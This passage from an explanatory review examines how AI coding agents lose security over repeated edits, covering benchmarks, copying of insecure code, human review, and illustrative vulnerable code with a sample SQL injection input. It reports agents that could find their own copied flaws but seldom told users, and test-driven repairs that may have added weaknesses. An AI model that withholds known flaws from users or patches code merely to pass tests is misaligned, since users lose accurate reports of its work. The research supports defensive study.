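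DryRun didn't compare the agents with human programmers either. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, offers a rough comparison. When users vibe coded, meaning they described what they wanted and left almost all the code to the agent, the changes introduced flaws detected by Semgrep at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. Some of this gap may reflect the people and projects, since vibe coders may be less experienced or may be working on prototypes where security matters less. The figures also count only the flaws introduced, so they don't show whether later changes removed them.

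### Access rules in a large system

*The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published by the security company Theori in July 2026, suggests that some protections work in small programs but fail in large ones. Theori scanned 27 small applications, all link shorteners or message boards, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built from scratch. It also scanned one large system, Gnuboard7, an established PHP message board that AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

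Flaws in access control, which let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions, made up 22 of 196 findings in the small applications (11%) and 66 of 238 in the large one (28%). In the small applications, the models usually handled simple rules correctly, such as stopping one user from editing another's post. In the large one, a user allowed to manage one board could also edit boards they had no rights to.

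A category's share of findings can rise just because other flaws become rarer. In the small applications, 71 of the 196 findings concerned overload, such as missing limits on requests, compared with 22 of 238 in the large system. Without the overload findings, the gap in access control's share is smaller but remains, at 18% of the rest in the small applications and 31% in the large system.

The two groups also differed in many ways besides size. The small applications were new, while Gnuboard7 had a long history and many more kinds of user. Theori did not scan the old version, so some of the 66 flaws may be older than the AI rewrite. The result therefore doesn't show that access control declined as the system grew.

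Like DryRun, Theori used its own scanner, which it sells. Theori checked the findings against the source code but ran no live attacks. It reports that this check discarded about 4% of findings in both groups, but its counts for the small applications fall from 260 to 196, a 25% drop.

The explanation is still plausible. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models do well on flaws that need little context and badly on those that require understanding the whole system. Many injection flaws can be spotted and fixed in a single line, and Theori found few of these. An access rule may apply to hundreds of functions, and each new feature is another place where it could be left out.

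In an academic audit, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 randomly chosen public web applications whose code was at least 90% AI-written. AI agents searched for flaws, and two of the researchers reviewed each candidate that survived automated checks. The audit found at least one flaw in 91% of the applications, and about two thirds of the 1,186 flaws were critical or high severity. Broken access control was again a main problem, along with injection and faulty logins. The researchers audited each application only once, so the study can't show whether the applications had become less secure over time.

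### Code structure and working features over long chains

Other researchers have followed agents through longer projects without measuring security. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent received a new requirement and had to extend its own earlier code without access to the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later checkpoints add more languages and more complex searches. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone has much more to rewrite later.

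They measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex:

**Mass of a function** = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

**Erosion** = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with every new branch. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to the main function instead of moving work into smaller functions, and the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints as a result.

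Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects at different points in their histories. Erosion rose in 53% of these, and much more slowly. On average, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded as the projects' and 2.3 times as verbose.

The comparison of speeds is less reliable than the comparison of levels. Each checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small, new program, while the human figures come from sampled changes to projects that were often mature. New programs may gain complexity faster regardless of who writes them. Still, human projects at every level of popularity had much lower erosion than the agents' code, so age alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

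Orlanski and colleagues then tried to stop the decay with better prompts. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another told the agent to plan before writing. With the list of bad habits, average erosion was a third to just over half lower, and average verbosity was about a third lower. But the code still tended to decay at about the same rate from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits ended with better code than it started with.

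This is probably because most of the growth is in duplicated structure, which rose by 96% over a project without the special prompts, while the density of wordy patterns rose by only 0.3%. A list of bad habits can make each new piece of code cleaner, which lowers the level from the first checkpoint on. But it does little about an early design that doesn't suit later requirements, because adding a branch or copying a function is much easier for the agent than reorganising the program. The agents also couldn't know what the next requirement would be.

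None of this measures security. Complex functions may make a missing check harder to notice, but a long, repetitive program can still have all its defences. The result does raise the question of whether security prompts only improve the starting level or also slow the decline. In the ten-rewrite experiments, asking for security reduced the losses but did not prevent them.

Current agents also break working features over long chains of requests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) rebuilt 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 real Python projects. They gave the chains to ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and ran hidden tests after every request. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest failure rate, breaking a previously passing test on a later request in 23% of attempts. The highest rate was 43%.

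If these tests attempted attacks, a lost defence would show up as a test that passes and later fails. But they check function, as do the tests in two similar benchmarks from October 2026. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents extend one feature over up to ten stages, and *EvoWeb* (2026) contains 320 cumulative requests across 32 web applications. After an agent made an error in FeatureArc, it failed to notice the error in about 95% of the following stages. Defences might be lost more often than ordinary features because agents rarely test them, or less often because many edits don't touch them. Adding attacks to the hidden tests in any of these benchmarks would help settle this.

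### How secure a single change is

Security in single tasks is much better documented, and it is low. In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. For each vulnerability, they removed the affected function, the whole file or a larger part of the project, and asked an agent to rewrite it. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and attacked the running program.

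The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with code that both worked and resisted the attacks on 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working code on 89.1% of tasks, but code that was also secure on only 24.7%, so 72% of its working solutions were insecure.

That is far above the 17% for GPT-5 on single requests in MT-Sec, but it doesn't mean that newer models write less secure code, because Wu and colleagues built every task around a flaw that had occurred in real software and favoured difficult cases. SusVibes uses the same approach, with 186 feature requests that human programmers had once implemented insecurely, and gives a similar result for older models. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework produced working code on 57% of the tasks and secure working code on 11.8%, so its insecure share was 79%. The insecure share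 depends so heavily on the choice of tasks that it can't be compared across benchmarks.

When the agents rebuilt a larger part of the project, fewer of their programs worked, but the share that was both working and secure stayed level or rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code may reproduce the original flaw by following the surrounding structure, while an agent writing a whole module can choose its own checks. If so, the flaws in Theori's large system may have come more from the number of rules it had to enforce than from its length.

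The type of flaw mattered more. Averaged over the six agents, 34% of attempts on memory-safety tasks produced code that worked and was secure, compared with 18% for access control and under 1% for tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information. Careful programmers normally include memory checks, but the rules for who may see which data depend on the application, and the instructions didn't give them.

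Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two others gained 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. In SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet's secure share rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, even when Zhao and colleagues told it which type of weakness to avoid.

These benchmarks test one change once, so a low security score does not show drift. An agent that writes an insecure function and leaves it alone for twenty more requests produces code with low security that gets no worse. Another agent's program might start secure and lose one defence at every tenth request, which a single-task benchmark would never detect.

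Security can drift as requests keep adding features, even if the agent never damages old code and is no more likely to leave a flaw in later features than in earlier ones. Suppose it leaves a flaw in one of every four new features. On average, the program has one flaw after four features and five after twenty. DryRun's racing game seems to have grown worse largely in this way. A control that only protects existing defences would not catch such flaws, because the new code never had the missing protection.

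## How an edit loses security and how the loss spreads

In these experiments, some security flaws came from edits that removed a working defence, and others from new code that never had one. Researchers have proposed four causes: requests that compete with security, growing complexity, imitation of insecure code nearby, and failure to carry lessons from one task to the next. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

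### Competing goals

A request usually states one goal, such as speed or a new feature, without saying that the program's defences must stay. Chen and colleagues see this as the root cause of degradation. In their account, the model balances function, speed, maintainability and security at every iteration, and the code gradually departs from security requirements that nothing enforces, which they call specification drift. The unprotected ten-step chains fit this account but don't test it, because none of the requests listed the defences to keep.

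Defences are easy to lose this way because they rarely affect ordinary use. A bounds check, for example, confirms that an access stays inside a block of memory. When the input is valid, the check only adds a little running time. A model that has to make the program faster without changing its functionality can delete the check, and every ordinary test will still pass.

In the experiment by Shukla and colleagues, the type of flaw depended on the request. Memory-safety errors made up 43% of the flaws under efficiency prompts but only 13% under feature prompts. Flaws under efficiency prompts were also more often critical (30% versus 18%). Under feature prompts, the largest group (30%) was concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. However, the sample feature prompts included requests for concurrent user sessions and asynchronous operations,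 so these errors may only reflect which features the researchers chose. The memory errors are better evidence of competing goals, since cutting memory checks is one way to meet a request for speed or lower memory use.

One of their case studies follows a secure memory-allocation function through ten efficiency prompts:

| Iteration | What GPT-4o changed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed bounds checks | The program reads or writes past the end of a block |
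| 3 | Reused memory unsafely | Old data leaks or gets overwritten |
| 5 | Added fixed buffers that are unsafe to share between threads | Two simultaneous calls overwrite each other's data |
| 7 | Wrote its own memory pool | Use-after-free errors |
| 10 | Added complex pointer arithmetic | A miscalculated address causes a buffer overflow |

A memory pool reserves a large block of memory once and hands out pieces of it, which can be faster than requesting memory from the system each time. Suppose one part of the program returns a piece to the pool but keeps its address, and the pool then gives the same piece to another user's request. If the first part uses the old address, it reads or changes the other user's data. This is a use-after-free error, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of a program.

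The repeated request probably links the missing bounds check to the use-after-free errors. The missing check didn't cause those errors, since a bounds check catches access outside a block and a use-after-free error comes from using a block after it has been freed. Once the model had made the easy optimizations, it could only gain more speed by taking over work that the standard memory functions had done safely. The missing check matters again at iteration 10, because nothing would then stop a miscalculated address from pointing outside its block.

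In another case, the later flaws follow more directly from the first. Asked vaguely to improve a database program, GPT-4o dropped parameterised queries at iteration 2 and was building queries by joining text at iteration 4, which can allow SQL injection. Shukla and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and describe each iteration in a single line, so the cases show how a chain of edits can go wrong but not how often it does.

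### Protections that nobody asks for

A better test of this explanation is to change only whether the instructions mention a protection. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Talk Isn't Code*, using programs that models wrote from scratch. One was a DNS resolver, which looks up the network address for a website's name. An attacker can try to send the resolver a forged answer before the real one arrives. To prevent this, the resolver can randomly capitalise letters of the name in its query and reject any reply that doesn't repeat the capitalisation exactly. An attacker who can't see the query then has to guess the pattern.

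When asked which security checks a resolver needs, 13 of 14 models named this one in at least one of three answers. Yet none of the 42 resolvers they wrote included it, and the attack succeeded every time. Li and colleagues then added one paragraph to the specification to ask for the check, and the attack's success rate fell to 34%. The specification already required a defence against another attack, and that attack's success rate stayed at 24%. The models knew about the missing check and most could write it, so it was missing mainly because nobody had asked for it. All the models ran inside Claude Code, and they included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

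Stating a requirement is not always enough, though. After the change, the attack still succeeded every time against two of the models. The specification already contained a rule limiting which parts of the internet's naming system a reply may cover, but the four Claude models sometimes broke it. The attack succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts both before and after the researchers added a worked example.

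The same study shows that passing ordinary tests is weak evidence of security. Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble messages from fragments. All three passed every test the agent could run, but 22 of 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded. When the model also had the full security specification, only 2 of 27 succeeded.

Test feedback may have made one model's code less secure. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's web forwarding programs succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% when it could run tests and repair its code. Li and colleagues suggest that repairs aimed at passing the tests can introduce new weaknesses. But each figure comes from about twelve attacks, so the difference is only two successes and could easily be chance.

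Orlanski and colleagues found a related pattern in SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs without seeing any tests. Between the first and last checkpoints, the pass rate fell from 80.1% to 62.2% on tests of error handling, but only from 62.7% to 57.7% on tests of general functionality. Error handling, like a security defence, matters only when something goes wrong, and the agents had to infer many of these cases from the specification. But later checkpoints add new and perhaps harder cases, so the drop doesn't prove that agents damaged error handling that had worked before.

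There is good evidence that agents leave out protections nobody requests, at least in new code. It is plausible that they delete existing protections for the same reason, but the evidence for this is mostly case studies and comparisons between broad kinds of prompt. A direct test would ask an agent to speed up the same program with and without a list of the defences it must keep.

### Complexity and lines changed

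Another explanation is that repeated edits make a program more complicated and therefore harder to change safely. Shukla and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between growth in complexity and the number of vulnerabilities. On average, a 10% increase in complexity came with 14.3% more vulnerabilities. But Chen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.16 between the number of lines changed and degradation.

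These results are compatible because complexity rises when an edit adds branches, while the number of lines changed measures only how much editing took place. Renaming a variable can change fifty lines without adding a branch. The simplification of `read_report` in the first section changed only a few lines and reduced the number of paths from two to one, yet it let attackers read files outside the reports folder.

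The studies also analyzed their data differently. Shukla and colleagues pooled all 400 versions from every prompt and iteration and compared complexity with the number of flaws. Chen and colleagues looked at each kind of prompt separately and asked whether chains with more changed lines were more likely to end worse. Separating the prompts removes the differences between them, which account for part of the pattern because feature requests led to both the most changed lines and the most degradation. Chen and colleagues also used a yes-or-no outcome, which carries less information than a count and so tends to weaken a correlation.

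The low correlations are also imprecise. If each one comes from the 24 chains for that prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the highest, 0.156, runs from about −0.26 to 0.53. The data are therefore compatible with either no link or a moderate link between lines changed and degradation.

The higher correlation has a different problem, since complexity and vulnerabilities can rise together without one causing the other. If every new feature adds five branches and one in four also adds a flaw, a longer chain will have more branches and more flaws, even if the extra branches never led the model to make a mistake. Simplifying the code afterwards would not remove any of those flaws.

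Shukla and colleagues tried to account for this with a regression, which estimates the link between complexity and vulnerabilities while holding the kind of prompt and the iteration number constant. Complexity remained a strong predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.64. Oddly, this is exactly the same as the simple correlation. Complexity grew over the iterations, so controlling for the iteration number should normally change the result. The match may be a coincidence or a reporting error. Like their analysis of variance, the regression also treats the versions as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than published.

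An experiment that lowers complexity directly would give better evidence about cause. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran one in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* but did not measure security. After each turn that changed code, their system sent the agent a list of the functions it had just edited with complexity above 6 and asked it to simplify them. A control group received the same reminders without the measurements.

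When GPT-6 Luna worked on SlopCodeBench with only the reminders, about 70% of its code's complexity was in functions with a complexity above 10, compared with almost none when it received the measurements. The simpler structure did not make the programs noticeably more correct. Across four models, feedback that also reported gaps in the agents' own tests changed the pass rate on SlopCodeBench's hidden tests by −1.7 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1).

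Much of the improvement probably came from splitting large functions into small ones. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, only 8–18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the four models. An agent can therefore satisfy a complexity limit without making the program's logic much simpler. Complexity may still make security checks easier to miss, especially in large systems, but so far the evidence supports it better as a warning sign than as a cause. Adding attacks to this experiment's hidden tests would show whether reducing complexity improves security.

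### Copying from the code nearby

The strongest evidence about cause comes from a November 2026 study at ETH Zurich. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project, so any difference in the new code's security must come from the surrounding code or from chance.

Their first experiment combined 24 web applications with four programming frameworks to make 96 tasks. In each task, the agent built the server side of a new application in a folder next to up to five finished ones. The new application didn't depend on its neighbours, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, and also ran each task with no neighbours. A new application counted as a success only if it passed all its functional tests and resisted all the prepared exploits. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus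 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task three times under each condition.

Insecure neighbouring code lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring code, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4 points. The 3.4-point loss is about ten of each agent's 288 attempts, which could be chance for any one agent. But all three agents did worse beside insecure code and better beside secure code, which makes a real effect more likely.

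The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. The researchers chose 20 places that once had a known memory-safety flaw, removed the code there and asked the agent to rewrite it. Each task had two versions. Similar code elsewhere in the project mostly or entirely followed a secure pattern in one version and an insecure pattern in the other. The researchers then built the project and ran an input known to trigger the original flaw.

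The difference was much larger here. Across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 points lower with the insecure version, with gaps of 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91% secure results beside secure code and 42% beside insecure code. In one task from the smart-card software OpenSC, GPT-5.6 Sol read a file with similar logic and copied its bounds check when there was one, but left the check out of the new code when the file lacked it.

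The gap is probably larger in these projects because an agent has to study the surrounding code to complete the task, whereas it could ignore the neighbouring web applications. But 35.4 points is not the expected loss from an ordinary edit, because the researchers selected places where a flaw had already occurred and where similar code existed to copy. They also had no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from insecure code doing harm and how much from secure code helping. They tested function only by checking whether the project built, so code that resisted the attack may have failed at its job.

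Insecure code mainly spread its own type of flaw. When the neighbouring applications had flaws that couldn't occur in the new one, the effects were small and inconsistent. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than simply becoming careless in a badly written project. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, increasing the number of neighbouring applications from one to five strengthened both the harm from insecure code and the benefit from secure code.

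### What prompts change

Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style, a common instruction, made copying worse. In the C and C++ projects, it raised the gaps from 25–49 points to 39–55. In the web applications, it doubled GLM 5.3's security loss when the neighbouring code was insecure, from 4.5 to 9.0 points.

In the C and C++ projects, telling agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every agent, and so did a general reminder, tried separately, to follow good security practice. Gaps of 11 to 32 points still remained. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time beside secure code but only 68% of the time beside insecure code.

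In the web applications, the warning about existing code also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, compared with the instruction to follow that code's style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the surrounding code, good or bad. Ideally, they would copy the good parts and reject the rest.

The agents could often find the flaws they had copied, but they rarely mentioned them unless asked. After GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote insecure C and C++ code, Sun and colleagues asked each agent in the same conversation whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its insecure results, and GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

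When asked in a separate branch of the conversation why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar insecure code in 76.5% of cases. The agents may have made up these explanations afterward, but the controlled comparison independently shows that the nearby code mattered. The 69.9% is harder to interpret because asking an agent about bugs invites it to look for some. The researchers didn't ask the same question of agents whose code was secure, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

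### A toy model of repeated copying

Sun and colleagues warn that copying could become a cycle, in which each insecure addition serves as a template for the next. Their experiments cover only one addition, but a simple invented model can show what might follow. Let s be the share of similar functions in a project that are secure, and suppose that:

**Chance that a new function is secure** = 0.42 + 0.49s

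If none of the existing functions are secure, the chance is 42%. If all of them are, it is 91%. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's two results in the C and C++ projects. The share stops changing, on average, when new functions are exactly as secure as the existing ones:

s = 0.42 + 0.49s

s = 0.42 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.82

The share of secure functions rises when it is below 82%, because new functions are then more secure on average than the existing ones, and falls when it is above 82%. The next table starts with ten similar functions and adds one at a time, assuming nobody repairs or deletes any.

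| Functions in total | Secure share if all ten were secure | Secure share if none were |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 24% |
| 100 | 88% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 74% |

Copying alone therefore doesn't have to cause a collapse. A perfectly secure project gets worse, but its share of secure functions levels off at about 82%. A very insecure project gets better, because the agent sometimes writes secure code even when it has only bad examples. The number of insecure functions keeps growing, though, and an attacker may need only one. The project that started with ten secure functions has about 12 insecure ones when it reaches 100 functions and about 160 when it reaches 1,000.

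The 82% depends on assuming that the agent's chance of writing secure code rises in a straight line with the share of its examples that are secure. The study doesn't report results for mixtures of secure and insecure code, so the true curve is unknown. Suppose instead that the agent follows the majority, with a 91% chance if more than half of the examples are secure and a 42% chance otherwise. The quality of the early code would then have a permanent effect, because a project that starts out secure would settle near 91%, while one that starts out insecure would stay near 42%.

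The model also treats the study's two versions as entirely secure and entirely insecure, although some probably contained exceptions. It assumes that every task is equally difficult and that the project accepts every addition. It leaves out edits that remove old defences, so a real project could do worse than the model predicts even if the straight line is right.

### Fixing a flaw and writing it again

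An agent could slow the drift by learning from its mistakes. For example, after fixing a missing limit once, it would include one in later code. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026), a University at Buffalo study published in November, tested whether agents do this. It used Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The researchers built 14 chains of small Python tasks, covering 12 types of weakness from the CWE catalogue. Each chain began with a task for which all three agents had written working but insecure code. The agent saw which security tests had failed, but not the name of the flaw, and tried to fix the code. If it succeeded, it worked on zero, three or six unrelated tasks. It then received two new tasks that could contain the same type of flaw. One was a variant of the original problem and the other a different problem.

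The agents could usually write the secure version, fixing the original flaw in 85.7% of cases. But in a new session they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of later attempts, close to the 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first task. The table compares this with other ways of keeping the lesson, averaged over all later tasks.

| What the agent had at the later task | Attempts with the same type of flaw |
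|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 27.5% |
| A new session after the fix | 26.7% |
| The same conversation as the fix | 19.2% |
| A new session with its own note about the fix | 15.0% |
| A new session with the PRECEPT library | 11.5% |

Keeping the conversation open helped only with variants of the original problem. On those, the rate fell from 36.7% to 13.9% when the new task came straight after the fix, and it was still 15.4% after six other tasks. On different problems with the same type of flaw, the rate didn't fall. The agents had apparently learned how to fix the original problem but not the general rule behind the fix.

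Notes had a similar weakness. No agent saved a lesson on its own, even with its memory features switched on. When asked, the agents wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of these notes described functions or data fields specific to the original task. The notes clearly helped with variants of that task, but the smaller improvement on different problems could be due to chance.

Published advice was too general to lower the rate much. Giving the agents all 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lowered it to 24.2%, and giving them just the relevant ones lowered it to 23.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. For example, one of the relevant principles for a program that stores users' data without any limit was only to validate the length of data. When the researchers rewrote such principles to say which kind of code they applied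 to and what to check there, the rate fell to 16.7%.

PRECEPT automates that rewriting. It runs the agent on training tasks and determines whether each failure happened because a principle was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict. A model then drafts a revision that applies to a whole class of code and leaves out the details of the training task. The system keeps the revision only if new runs suggest that it makes the code more secure without clearly breaking more programs. For example, one principle covered redirects, which send a visitor to another page. Early on, an agent that had read it still wrote code that accepted any destination. A later version led to a check that let `//evil.com` through, so the system revised the principle again.

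With the finished library, 97–98% of the agents' working code was secure on unfamiliar tasks from the same benchmark, up from 80–82%. For the 11.5% result on the chains, Guo and colleagues gave the agent the library only at the later task. When the agent had the library from the beginning, it often avoided the first mistake. In the 17 cases where it still made the mistake and fixed it, the same type of flaw came back in 24.5% of later attempts, compared with 32.0% for the same cases without the library.

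These gains have so far been limited to small tasks, and most of the results come from one model. On the real projects in SusVibes, about 13% of Codex's working code was secure with or without a learned library. Guo and colleagues looked at 30 tasks where the agent had written working but insecure code. About half required knowledge of how that project enforced its rules. In ten of them, the agent never opened the library, and in most of the others it didn't return to it after starting to edit.

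A project's own code may be a better place to keep such lessons. A repaired function stays in the project, where the next agent may copy it, while a fix that exists only in a conversation is lost by the next session. Sun and colleagues recommend fixing known flaws before giving an agent new work, and their finding that secure examples help supports this. Neither study has tested this approach over a long series of edits.

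## Review by a person between iterations

A person who reads the code between edits could catch both a defence that the agent deleted and a new feature that never had one. Shukla and colleagues make this their main advice to developers who use a language model to improve code repeatedly. They give five rules:

- Developers must review the code between iterations, as the primary defence against degradation.
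- A model may run at most three iterations in a row without human review, and each review resets the count.
- Thorough security reviews, with both tools and expert judgement, should follow each iteration instead of waiting until the end.
- Static analysers should check the code between iterations, as a complement to human review and not a replacement for it.
- Developers should be especially careful when the code's complexity rises sharply.

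If a developer reviews the code after every iteration, a limit of three iterations without review has no effect. The most sensible reading of these rules is that the developer does a quick check after each iteration and a full review at least every third.

### What the experiment left untested

The experiment behind these rules can't show how much human review helps, because none of its 40 chains included any. Shukla and colleagues left people out on purpose to isolate what the model does alone. They expect that normal review would prevent some of the damage, which is plausible.

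People examined every version in the experiment, but only to count flaws alongside the static analysers. The published total of 387 flaws combines both sources, so it is unclear how many people found that the tools had missed. A count of those flaws would have been good evidence for the claim that automated tools can't replace human experts.

Shukla and colleagues' data also give no direct support for a limit of three over two or five. When they compared the iterations in pairs, iterations 1–3 differed significantly from iterations 8–10, but no iteration differed significantly from the next. The increase from one iteration to the next may have been too small to detect, so this doesn't prove that the early iterations were safe. The limit of three may come from how they grouped the iterations into early, middle and late.

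Serious flaws can also appear within three iterations. In the case studies, the memory-allocation function lost its bounds checks in iteration 1 and the database function lost its parameterised queries in iteration 2. Early rewrites averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each. A developer who first reviews the code after iteration 3 will often be looking at flawed code, so the rule only works if reviewers are good at finding the flaws.

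### Comparing with the last trusted version

Code review tools normally show a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. This works well when one edit does all the damage, but several edits that each look acceptable can remove a protection between them. In this invented example, a web page lists a customer's orders:

```python
# orders.py
def find_orders(customer):
    customer = int(customer)
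    return db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [customer])

# web.py
orders = find_orders(request.args["customer"])
```

The code has two defences against SQL injection. The call to `int` raises an error unless the visitor typed a number, and the question mark makes the query parameterised. An agent then makes three edits:

| Edit | Request | What the agent changes | Why a reviewer might accept it |
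|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simplify the query | Puts the value directly into the query text | The value is always a number |
| 2 | Show a clear message for bad input | Moves `int` from `orders.py` to `web.py` | The check has moved but still runs |
| 3 | Accept new customer codes such as C-1042 | Removes `int` from `web.py` | The new codes contain letters |

Afterwards the program looks like this:

```python
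# orders.py
def find_orders(customer):
    return db.query(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{customer}'")

# web.py
orders = find_orders(request.args["customer"])
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` now receives every customer's orders. A strict reviewer would have rejected the first edit, because putting values into query text is a well-known bad habit. But nobody could exploit the program after the first or second edit, so an attack test would have passed both times. The third edit made the attack possible, but its diff shows only a change in `web.py`, and the unsafe query is in another file.

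Comparing the final program with the original reveals much more. The second edit added `int` to the line in `web.py` and the third removed it, so that line is the same in both. The only difference is one short function, which has lost both of its defences.

A reviewer looking for drift needs to compare the code with the last trusted version as well as with the previous edit. For each protection in the trusted version, the reviewer should find where it is now and check that users' input still passes through it. A protection stops working if nothing calls it, even if its code is still in the project.

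New features need a different check because the trusted version has no earlier copy of them to compare against. For example, if every existing page checks the user's permissions, the reviewer should confirm that the new page does too.

Reviewers should compare new code with the last version that somebody reviewed for security, which is often older than the last one the team accepted. If each accepted edit becomes the new baseline, and the first edit removes a parameterised query, later comparisons will not show the removal. After ten large features, however, the difference from the reviewed version may run to thousands of lines, and few people will read it all with care.

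### How often reviewers find a flaw

OWASP calls security-focused code review probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). Results from controlled experiments are less encouraging.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers hid one of two vulnerabilities in the code without telling participants that the study was about security. One version allowed SQL injection. The other didn't check for negative numbers when employees bought extra days off, so someone who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying.

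After the first review, the researchers warned the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again.

| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found it in the first review | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| No check for negative numbers | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, and a simple check fixes either one. But SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable pattern, while a calculation without a check looks like ordinary code. This makes drift harder to catch, because deleting a check can also leave code that looks ordinary. About two thirds of the reviewers who were given the code with the missing check never found the flaw, even after the warning.

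Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, then tested whether better instructions help. They gave 150 participants a 160-line change to review that registers users for a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions, and the rest were asked to focus on security. Among the security groups, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a checklist with seven items chosen for this change.

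| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Simply asking reviewers to consider security made them about four and a half times as likely to find a vulnerability. Averaged over both flaws, detection rose from 12% without instructions to 54% in the three security groups. The paper reports an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates changes in probability when the rates are this high.

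The checklists made no significant difference, although both included items about these flaws. So even reviewers who knew what to look for missed nearly half of the vulnerabilities in code short enough to fit on one web page.

Hiring more senior reviewers may not solve this. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, reports a study of 30 people hired to review the security of a content management system. Their effectiveness was low overall and varied greatly, and neither experience nor education predicted it. In the 2021 experiment, years of professional experience also made no significant difference, but people who reviewed code often, or who thought about security when writing their own code, found more vulnerabilities.

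These rates may be lower than those in real projects. The two online experiments used volunteers who were reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and people may be more careful with a system they are responsible for. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. But in another study they cite, only about 1% of the review comments in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, were about possible security flaws. This suggests that most reviewers are looking for other kinds of problems.

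None of these experiments tested whether reviewers notice that a defence has disappeared, which is the central task in catching drift. The participants looked for flaws in new code and had no secure earlier version to compare it with. A deleted check could be easier to notice because the diff highlights the line, or harder if the agent has rewritten the whole function and the check is one of forty deleted lines. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the three edits above, with either the latest diff or the full comparison.

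### Missed flaws after a reset

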